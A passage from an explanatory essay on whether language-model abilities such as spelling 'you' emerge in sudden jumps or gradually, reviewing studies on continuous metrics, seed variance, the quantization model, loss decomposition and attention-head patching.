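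The measurement could be made for the Shakespeare model by saving the weights after every update from 150 to 400, which would take less than 4 gigabytes of storage. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rose at much the same pace before, during and after steps 230 to 250, the sudden appearance of "you" would be an effect of how the text was generated. If it rose several times faster in that interval, and the same happened at many other positions, the jump would be in the model's predictions.

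## Whether jumps remain under continuous measures and across random seeds

Nobody has published the probability of each character in "you" at closely spaced checkpoints, so evidence on whether a model's predictions can jump has to come from other models. In tests by several groups, jumps have remained under a continuous measure of the same ability often enough that all-or-nothing scoring, the cause Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, can't be the general explanation. A continuous measure should remove any jump that the scoring creates.

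### Exam questions and the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against the pretraining loss (the average loss on the training text) instead of model size. The points for all three models fell on nearly the same curve, so models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size.

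On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (exam questions with four options), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, was already falling before that point. But a model can lower its Brier score without learning any answers. It scores 1.5 on average if it always puts all its probability on option A, and 0.75 if it gives every option 25%. The models' scores did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold, so the earlier improvement could have come entirely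 from spreading probability more evenly across the options.

The same point weakens a result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps in LaMDA's performance disappeared when measured with the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculate that, if the published scores were averages over the options, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks.

However, the curves for MMLU and C-Eval bend at the threshold rather than jump, and Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" after it. The horizontal axis also shows loss rather than time, and loss falls so slowly late in training that a short stretch of the axis can represent training on a great deal of text. The results are good evidence that the flat part of the curve was real, but not that the improvement afterwards was fast.

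### Why one task can change while the loss barely moves

The pretraining loss is an average over all the text, so a large change in the loss on a small part of the text barely changes the average. Suppose the characters that complete "you" after a "y" make up 1% of a text. If the loss on each of them falls by 1 nat, their probabilities rise 2.7-fold, but the average loss falls by only 0.01.

Test questions may also be unlike anything in the training text, and the answers then depend on how the model generalises as well as on how closely it fits that text. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

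A continuous measure can also improve without the model getting better at the task. As a model gets better at English in general, it may give more probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones. Du and colleagues cite a study in which these probabilities diverged only at the end of training. Berti and colleagues make a similar criticism of token edit distance. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, its answer can be one edit away from the right one but is off by 7,000.

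Continuous measures are still useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes models trained on 25 different text datasets. Likelihood-based measures made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the final compute. This is compatible with a late bend in the MMLU curve, because general fluency may indicate which models will do well before any of them can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

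### Invented biographies in web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, created a task that models could solve only by memorising. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and mixed the biographies into ordinary web text. The models then had to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly under greedy decoding.

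The table shows the results for models with 70 million weights, which trained on 32 billion tokens. Guessing would give about 0.4%.

| Biographies as a share of training text | Facts recalled, mean of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained a model on 16 times as much text, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost nothing. They also found a threshold in model size. With the share fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain size, recall rose quickly to more than 60%.

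The sharpest change came from training on fewer biographies and repeating each one more often. A model with 410 million weights recalled 0.4% of the facts when trained on all 1.28 million biographies, 1.2% when trained on 62.5% of them, and 39.8% when trained on 56.25%.

Greedy decoding and exact-match scoring can exaggerate a jump, but they did not create the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found, because the thresholds also appear in the validation loss.

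Their explanation is that a model has limited room and fills it like someone packing a knapsack. Let *M* be the model's capacity in bits and *r* the share of biographies. If each fact comes up with frequency *p* within the biographies, using one more bit to store facts lowers the overall loss by *rp*. The loss on web text follows a power law, C + A/M^α, so using that bit on web text instead lowers the overall loss by

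(1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

As *M* grows, this gain shrinks smoothly. Once it drops below *rp*, extra capacity is best used to store facts, so the best allocation changes abruptly even though the two gains change gradually. The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The web-text loss implied an exponent of 1.28, reasonably close to the 1.15 found in the experiment.

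This explanation probably doesn't apply to Hong and Hong's model. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that models can store about two bits per weight, or about 7 million bits for a model with 3.6 million weights. Tao Hong's similar model reached a loss of 1.45, or about 2.1 bits per character, so the million characters of training text contain only about 2 million bits. Capacity would therefore hardly have limited which words the model could learn. Gu and colleagues also found their thresholds mainly by comparing separately trained models, which is weak evidence about how fast a single model changes.

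### Reversals within a single run

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found large changes in accuracy within a single training run. They tested checkpoints of OLMo3, an openly released family of models, on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contains sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next sum breaks the pattern, so the model has to calculate instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-weight model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

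The reversals remained when Wen and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The same model's performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable. When they trained a checkpoint for one more update, the probabilities hardly changed, even with a high learning rate.

This is the most direct evidence so far that updates that each have a negligible effect can add up to a large change in a continuous measure. It doesn't show how quickly the change happened, because training on 20 billion tokens involves many updates and the probabilities could have moved gradually between the checkpoints.

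### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Most graphs of sudden improvement show one run at each model size. To see how much depends on chance, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. For counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size, trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on 60. For adding long numbers, they used 200 seeds per size, trained on lengths of up to 35 and tested on 40.

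At many sizes, runs with the same design, data and settings split into two clusters, one that handled the longer problems well and one that mostly failed. If someone trains only one model per size, the graph jumps when a run from the failing cluster at one size is followed by a run from the successful cluster at the next. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues got an abrupt curve with seed 93 and a nearly straight one with seed 205.

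To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, they used the largest loss on any token in an answer:

error = average over test examples of maxᵢ ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on token *i*, given the correct tokens before it. One bad digit in a long sum has little effect on the average loss, so the measure uses the largest loss instead. The clusters remained under this measure, which is still continuous because the largest loss changes continuously if every token's loss does.

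Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with about half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, doing this 80 times for each mixture.

| MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
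|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | About 25% or more in every run |

Guessing gives 25%, so a run near 0% was failing to answer in the required format. Much of the difference between the clusters therefore came from whether a model had learned to reply with an option letter, a simpler skill than knowing the answers.

With 10% MMLU questions, the loss on the answers also formed more than one cluster. Hartigan's dip test, which compares the results with the closest single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001, so chance would rarely produce such a clear split if the true distribution had only one peak. With 5%, the weak runs formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. The distribution of loss on the ordinary training text had a single smooth peak.

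Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between runs on a grammar task. Their models had to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. Moving the first auxiliary verb gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". The training questions fitted both rules. When 10% of the sentences that suggest the right rule were nested like the unicorn sentence, some runs scored 0% and others 80% to 100%.

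Their position differs from both Wei and colleagues' and Schaeffer and colleagues'. They hold that the jump is real in each run, because a model either has or hasn't learned the skill, but that the probability of learning it changes continuously with scale. They did find one abrupt change in the distribution of results across runs. A cluster of successful runs appeared once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, although most runs at that size still failed.

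Thresholds can also occur without such clusters. At a 35% share of biographies, Gu and colleagues' three runs recalled 27.5% of the facts on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The standard deviation would have been over 40 points if one run had recalled about 80% and the others nothing.

Hong and Hong's runs probably did not split into successes and failures either, since Hong and Hong report that all five made the change in the same range of steps. Zhao and colleagues found clusters on specific skills, mostly in tests that differed from the training data, whereas writing Shakespeare's words after training on Shakespeare is much closer to ordinary text prediction. Runs are more likely to differ in timing, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that Pythia models gain some abilities abruptly and at random times.

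### What an average over runs can hide

Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the share of successful runs at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in equal steps, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%, even though every run scores either 0% or 90%.

Large surveys of models have the same limitation. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed two collections, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is good evidence that models don't all improve suddenly at the same scale, but individual models could still have jumped at different scales.

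Hong and Hong averaged all their measures over five seeds. The invented figures below show how averaging could affect the measured chance of completing "you" after a "y".

| Update | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 220 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| 240 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| 260 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 52% |
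| 280 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 66% |
| 300 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Every run jumps, but the average rises steadily, by 14 points per checkpoint. Even modest differences in when the runs jump make the average rise much more gradually. If each run follows an S-curve that takes 20 updates to rise from 10% to 90%, and the midpoints vary with a standard deviation of 20 updates, the average of many runs takes about 55 updates to make the same rise.

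Averaging can't do the reverse and turn gradual runs into a jump. The slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

dm̄/dt = (1/5) Σᵢ dmᵢ/dt

The average across the five runs can never rise more steeply than the steepest run. If the average word length really rose from 1.5 to 2.5 letters between steps 230 and 250, at least one run changed that fast, and all five must have changed at nearly the same time.

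The number of different correct words is harder to interpret because its average grew fastest over a much longer period, from step 250 to step 400. The average could grow this way if the five runs each changed quickly but at different times, or if each changed slowly. Hong and Hong report that all the runs changed in the same range of steps, so differences in timing are unlikely to explain the full length of this period.

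The standard deviation across runs would help distinguish these cases. At update 240 in the table, it is about 34 points, which would appear as a very wide error band. A narrow band throughout the rise would mean that the runs had changed together. Plotting each run separately, or aligning the runs at their midpoints before averaging, would distinguish the cases more clearly.

### Whether something smoother lies underneath

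A sceptic can reply that a continuous score may still be a steep function of something that changes gradually, as the KL divergence is of spelling accuracy. But there is a limit to how much steepness can come from the loss or the probability. Suppose the model is choosing between a right and a wrong answer, and *d* is the score of the right one minus the score of the wrong one. Then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

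loss = ln(1 + e^(−d))

When *d* changes by 1, the loss changes by less than 1 and the probability by less than a quarter. If two clusters of runs differ by 3 in loss, they must differ by more than 3 in *d*. The gap therefore isn't magnified by using loss as the measure, and its cause must be earlier in the network.

The reply works better for the reversals in OLMo3. If the right and wrong answers are the only likely ones, the difference between their probabilities goes from +0.8 to −0.8 when *d* falls from 2.2 to −2.2. If that fall is spread evenly over 1,000 updates, *d* changes by only 0.0044 per update, which would explain why a single update seemed to do nothing.

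Suppose the probability of "u" after "yo" rose from 10% to 90% between steps 230 and 250, and a space was the only other likely character. The score for "u" minus the score for the space would have to grow by an average of 0.22 per update. If it had grown at that rate since the start of training, it would have begun at about −53. But an untrained model gives all 65 characters roughly the same probability, so the difference begins near zero. The scores would have to change much faster during the transition than before it, and someone who doubts that the jump is real would have to look for gradual change in the attention patterns or the weights.

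The change inside the network may well be gradual. In Gopalani and Hu's small transformer, attention to the correct positions grew more gradually than the loss fell. But a sceptic who relies on this has conceded that the model's predictions changed quickly and that the choice of score did not create the jump. That position is very close to the view that many small updates add up to a real jump. The remaining dispute is over whether "ability" should mean the gradual change inside the network or the sudden change in what the model can do.

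The reply may also be impossible to refute, because the weights always change in small steps and someone can always point to a quantity that changed gradually. The reply would be much more convincing if the sceptic named the quantity in advance and used it to predict when "you" would appear.

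## Whether a smooth loss curve hides many jumps

In Hong and Hong's experiment, words appeared while the loss fell smoothly. The smooth curve doesn't rule out sudden jumps, because the average loss can fall steadily if different words jump at different times.

### Adding up S-curves

Suppose a model learns five equally common words. The loss on each word falls along an S-curve and takes 22 updates to go from 10% to 90% of its total fall. The midpoints of successive curves are 20 updates apart. The table shows how much of the fall is complete.

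| Update | "the" | "you" | "with" | "night" | "crown" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 220 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 240 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| 260 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 2% | 70% |
| 280 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 90% |

The loss on each word falls by 5% of its total drop in its fastest update. Between updates 200 and 280, the average loss falls by 0.8% to 1.2% of its total drop in each update. With ten words spaced 10 updates apart, this unevenness would almost disappear.

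A smooth loss curve can therefore occur whether a model learns "the", "you" and many rarer words suddenly, one after another, or learns all of them slowly.

But the jumps average into a smooth curve only if they come at different times. If all five words had the same midpoint, the average curve would be as steep as the curve for each word. This is a problem for Hong and Hong, who hold that the text as a whole changed around steps 230 to 250. In Tao Hong's earlier run, the loss fell by an average of about 0.02 per 20 updates, though probably faster near the start. If the loss on 10% of the characters had dropped by 1 between steps 230 and 250, the average loss would have fallen by an extra 0.1, which should be easy to see. So "you" alone could have jumped without visibly changing the loss curve, but a large group of words could hardly have done so together.

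### Which words come first

Language models learn words at very different times. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen followed 611 words in four models, at about 200 checkpoints. They averaged the loss on each word over up to 512 places in the text and fitted an S-curve to the averages. They counted a word as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from random guessing to the lowest level it reached. "The" and "you" were among the first words learned in all four models, and "giraffe" and "zebra" were among the last. A word's frequency alone explained more than 90% of the variation in when a model learned it.

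The fitted S-curves don't show that the models learned each word suddenly. Chang and Bergen used a logarithmic scale for training time, and an S-curve can also fit data that have no plateau. For the word "for" in one model, the data matched only the last part of an S-curve, and the fitted curve started at a loss of about 157,000 bits, although random guessing gives only 14.9 bits.

Early in training, the predictions came close to plain word frequencies, which made "lollipop" temporarily less likely than under random guessing. The predictions then moved towards the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens, before becoming more complex. These models treated each of the 611 words as a single token, so they did not have to spell them. A character-level model would do the equivalent by learning that "o" is common, then that "o" often follows "y", and then that "u" often follows "yo".

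Many words could still jump together if a model quickly learned to use one more letter of context. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, saw something like this in BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps with all three random seeds. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes were abrupt even when measured continuously, by the attention on the related word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence.

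Chen and colleagues also hid one word in passages of different lengths and measured the probability BERT gave to the right word. When the attention heads changed, this probability rose for every length, apparently at the same time. They warned that their checkpoints were sparse at that stage, so the rises may have come one after another.

In other runs, they penalised the model for attending to grammatically related words. It then improved in separate jumps, on the longest passages first and on shorter ones later, while its overall loss fell gradually. Both kinds of run fit the arithmetic above, because the loss dropped steeply only when the jumps seemed to coincide. But the penalised model jumped earlier in training, when checkpoints were more frequent, so the spacing of checkpoints may explain part of the contrast.

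### The quantization model

If the loss is a sum of many jumps, the sizes and times of those jumps should explain its shape. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory of this kind. They assume that

- a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not
- the model learns the most frequently used skills first
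- the frequencies follow a power law, so the *k*-th most used skill helps with a share p_k of all predictions, where p_k is proportional to 1/k^(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant. Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on it from *b* to *a*. After the model has learned the first *n* skills, the average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ a + C / n^α

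where *C* is a constant. The loss follows a smooth power law even though every skill arrives in a single jump.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 versions of the parity task, each with its own set of three bits that determine the answer. With α set to 0.4, the most common version made up about 35% of the examples, the tenth 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. The loss on each version plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different versions, while the average loss fell smoothly. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the hundredth version would take about 630 times as long to learn as the first. The measured relationship was weaker and implies a factor of about 185.

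This shows that the mechanism can work, but networks are known to learn parity abruptly. The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They call the first kind of token monogenic, like a trait that depends on one gene, and the others polygenic, because they seem to need several skills.

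In "you", the "u" might be close to monogenic, since the model can largely predict it from the "y" before the "o". The space after "you" is more likely to be polygenic, because the model also has to rule out "your", "young" and "youth".

The theory is hard to refute because any loss curve fits it, with a sharp curve counted as one skill and a gradual curve as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume a smooth process than to suppose that most tokens depend on many hidden jumps. They also had only one run of each model size, so some of the sharp curves could be noise.

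As a further test, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of the weight changes that would improve the model's prediction of each one. Many groups had a recognizable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty in the measured exponent at 0.2 or more, so this is only weak support for the theory.

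### Later tests of the theory

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks of different frequencies and measured how much smoother the average loss was than the losses on individual tasks. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to make its transition as the loss on the median task. The median was a good choice because using the sharpest task would have exaggerated the contrast.

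They also looked at tasks that need two skills. Each answer depended on two hidden bits and was 0 only if both bits were 1. A network that has learned to compute only one of the bits can determine the answer when that bit is 0, but when it is 1, both answers are equally likely. Its average uncertainty is therefore half a bit. On one such task, the loss paused near half a bit, then dropped again when the network learned the second skill. A character-level model could learn "you" in similar stages, with the "u" first and the closing space later.

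Minniti and colleagues then trained a transformer to write numbers in English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They split its progress into 13 components. Three gained nearly all their effect within the first saved interval, and the rest did so in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500. The method requires each prediction either to use a component or not, but it does not require components to arrive suddenly, so the timing is evidence of how the model learned. However, number names follow a few strict rules, and Minniti and colleagues did not test ordinary text. They say that future work on less structured tasks must check whether the same components appear in different runs.

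The evidence from large language models is mainly about the order in which they learn tasks. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of several model families on 91 simple tasks. The order in which models first reached a fixed accuracy was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a combined task, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, emerged no earlier than its component tasks. However, the models were substantially less similar when progress was measured relative to each model's best score. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, and answers were scored by exact match. The results support a consistent order of learning, but gradual learning could produce the same order.

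Other theorists accept that there are many skills but question how models learn them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skill frequencies that Michaud and colleagues assumed. But its model suggests that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel, which would also give a smooth loss. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. Its alternative model also assumes discrete skills, so a better fit would not settle whether skills are discrete.

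The theory has become a popular starting point. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive type of network should learn more efficiently, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive how the loss depends on model size and the amount of data. Using the theory in these ways doesn't test whether models learn skills in jumps.

### Looking for jumps in particular directions

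Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method called POLCA to find hidden jumps without choosing the skills in advance. It splits the loss both by example and by direction of movement in the weights. A direction is a set of fixed proportions in which many weights change together, such as one rising by 3 units for every 2 units another falls. Splitting by direction suits distributed updates, where the change in any single weight may mean very little.

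The method has three steps.

1. Choose the directions. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run.
2. Divide up the loss. For each example and each direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it. Add a small correction for curvature. Adding these amounts up over time gives one curve for each example and direction.
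3. Group the curves. For each direction, remove the examples whose curve rose overall, then use a clustering algorithm to find examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with about 9 million weights that added two three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer need a carry. In 346 + 278, for example, 6 + 8 makes 14, so the tens digit includes an extra 1. When they grouped the digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digit's position in the answer. At best, 51% of the digits in a group needed a carry, which is uninformative because nearly half of all tens and hundreds digits need one when the numbers are random. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group needed a carry.

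They then looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. They found none in the groups made from ordinary loss curves, but 36% of the POLCA groups had them. The figure fell to 3% when they used random directions instead of high-curvature ones, so splitting the loss in arbitrary ways rarely produces late breakthroughs. Carrying was easier to find, since the best group from random directions was still 90% carries.

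However, Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the 36% figure reflects when the curves accelerated, not how sharply.

The English experiment used a model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, and covered 12,600 tokens. Of the 30 directions, 26 lowered the average loss, and 22 of those had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the curve for noun phrases that rename the noun before them mirrored the curve for similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. The curves for some groups changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. The descriptions came partly from manual inspection, and only the arithmetic experiment included a comparison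 with random directions.

A sharp jump along one direction doesn't necessarily make a word appear suddenly. The model computes its probabilities from all its weights together, so smaller changes along other directions can smooth out the jump. In these English examples, the loss on the tokens themselves was smooth. The examples are good evidence that learning has hidden structure, but weaker evidence that the model's output jumps.

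POLCA could still help explain word formation, but it would need checkpoints spaced more closely. In the English experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues analysed checkpoints 200 steps apart, so a change as quick as the one from "yo" to "you" in Hong and Hong's model could happen entirely between two of them.

### Curves that look abrupt by chance

The more curves the loss is split into, the more likely it is that some will look abrupt by chance. A few batches of training text with many "you"s could briefly speed up the model's improvement on "you". If such fluctuations made 1% of gradual curves look like jumps, plotting the curves of 1,000 words would produce about ten false jumps. Splitting each of those curves along 50 directions would produce 50,000 curves and about 500 false jumps.

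Repeating the run with a different seed is the best protection against false jumps. If false jumps are independent between runs, the expected number of words with one in both runs is only about 0.1 out of 1,000. Michaud and colleagues suggested using several seeds for this reason. Each word should also jump at roughly the same point in each run.

A researcher could find groups of examples using half of the held-out text, then check whether similar examples in the other half jump at the same time. This would expose groups that reflect quirks of the chosen examples, but not a lucky stretch of training, because both halves are tested on the same weights.

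Researchers should also choose the words and define a jump before looking at the curves. If they can't, a stricter test can compensate. To keep the chance of any false jump among 1,000 words below 5%, each word would have to pass a test that gradual curves pass by chance only 0.005% of the time. Running the test on random groups of the same size, or on gradual curves with realistic noise added, would show how often it falsely detects a jump.

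For the Shakespeare model, one could take the 200 most common words in the training text and count how many updates the loss on each word takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total fall. If, for every seed, the median word took 20 updates and the overall loss took several hundred, the smooth loss curve would be hiding real jumps. If the median word took nearly as long as the overall loss, most words would have improved gradually, even if a few of their curves looked sharp.

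## Whether the change is spread across the network and whether partial progress counts

If the model does start producing "you" suddenly, the cause could be small changes all over the network, or mostly one attention head that learns to attend to the previous letter. Whether the change counts as distributed depends on the definition, because the same change can be widespread in one sense and concentrated in another.

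### Weights, heads and directions

Nearly every update changes nearly every weight, so the number of weights that changed is a poor measure of how widely a change is spread. Hong and Hong's model has 48 heads, each with about 25,000 weights if the model has the usual proportions, so even a change confined to one head could involve that many weights. Counting heads is more informative because it shows whether the effect depends on one component or many.

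A change that involves many weights can also lie in very few directions. Take a table of 192 × 192 weights, and suppose training changes the weight in row *i* and column *j* by

ΔWᵢⱼ = uᵢ × vⱼ

All 36,864 weights can change, but 384 numbers (192 values of *u* and 192 of *v*) determine the change. Such a change has rank one, and the sum of a few of them has low rank. The gradient from a single character position always has this form. An update combines the gradients from thousands of positions, so its rank could be as high as 192, or close to one if those gradients mostly point in similar directions.

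Training seems to use few directions on some simple tasks. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that transformers learning modular addition moved within 3 or 4 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, proved that an attention model's training can stay on a low-dimensional surface, where a handful of numbers describes it. Their proof covers a class of artificial tasks that includes predicting a token from the few before it. Spelling may well need more directions because it involves many separate letter combinations.

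### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

The most direct evidence about heads in real language models comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. The tasks included finishing a string that had appeared once in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in a sentence about Mary and John. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied between seeds, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

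To find out which heads were responsible, they compared the checkpoints on either side of the jump.

1. They gave the later model the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of each head.
2. They gave the earlier model the same prompt, replaced the pattern of one head with the later version, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
3. They ranked the heads by this effect and replaced the patterns of up to 16 of the top heads together.

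Replacing the patterns together recovered most of the jump. No single head's pattern was enough to do this, and replacing more patterns raised the probability further. In the string-copying task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the task required both heads.

The ability was therefore distributed across heads, but not across the whole network. Sixteen heads is about 4% of the 384 in the largest of these models. The heads also differed somewhat between examples of the same task. For two different strings in the copying task, the two sets of 16 shared about six heads on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

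All the other weights in the patched model came from the earlier checkpoint, so the rest of the mechanism must have been largely in place before the jump. This is good evidence that progress can accumulate before it shows in the model's output. However, an attention pattern that selects the right token also supplies part of the answer, as it did when Gopalani and Hu strengthened the correct attention in their small transformer. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. Replacing the patterns of 16 randomly chosen heads would show how much that choice matters.

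The probability could have climbed steadily over hundreds of updates and still look abrupt in the Pythia checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps and about 2 billion tokens apart after step 1,000. That gap is only 0.7% of the full run, but it is longer than Hong and Hong's whole 600-step experiment. Baherwani and colleagues also trained their own models with 160 million weights and tested them every ten steps. They used these runs to compare when abilities appeared after different kinds of early training, but the same data could show how long each rise took.

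### Heads that share the work

Several heads can contribute to an ability in different ways. Suppose four heads are equally important.

| How the heads share the work | Ability left without one head | Ability left with only one head |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds a quarter | 75% | 25% |
| Any one is enough | 100% | 100% |
| All four are necessary | 0% | 0% |

The common test of removing one head at a time can therefore make an ability look as if it depends on no head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found a case like this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained a small transformer on sequences that showed two labeled pictures and then repeated one, and the model had to give the repeated picture's label. It did this with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it.

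All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. The model got about 98% of answers right with either the strongest head alone or only the other seven. Removing any of the other seven made almost no difference. Each head could also learn the task alone, though more slowly.

The loss in this experiment plateaued for a long time and then fell suddenly. To find the cause, Singh and colleagues held parts of the network's internal activity at chosen values throughout training and observed how the rest learned. They identified three subcircuits that each developed smoothly and concluded that their interaction may have caused the sudden fall. This supports the view that gradual changes in several components can together produce a real jump. However, the task requires both matching and copying, while a model can improve its spelling in many separate ways.

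### A structure for counting characters

Deciding where to break a line is a task closer to character-level text. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on artificial text with lines of a fixed width. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line.

During training, the model's hidden states came to lie along a curve, with lower counts towards one end and higher ones towards the other. The curve formed around when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Chaudhari removed, at different points in training, the part of the hidden states that contained the curve. This made no difference early on, but it worsened the predictions more and more as the curve formed.

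The progressive effect suggests that the structure was already useful when half-formed. That makes sense for counting, since a model can raise the probability of a line break using only a signal that the line is nearly full. Partial information also helps with spelling, since even one earlier letter makes the next easier to predict.

In the same experiment, the updates to the attention weights had low rank, so the change was concentrated in a few directions even if it was distributed across many weights. The loss surface briefly curved downwards in one direction, as it does near a saddle point. Smaller starting weights slowed the transition, which also fits an escape from a saddle point.

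Large models can have similarly compact structures. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released model with about 8 billion weights, represents the number of characters in a line. The average hidden states for different counts are arranged like a spiral staircase. Three directions are enough to show this shape, although each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

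### The argument for a chance final step

The parts of a mechanism don't have to accumulate gradually. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that the last missing parts have to appear together by chance, and that having all but one of them gives no benefit.

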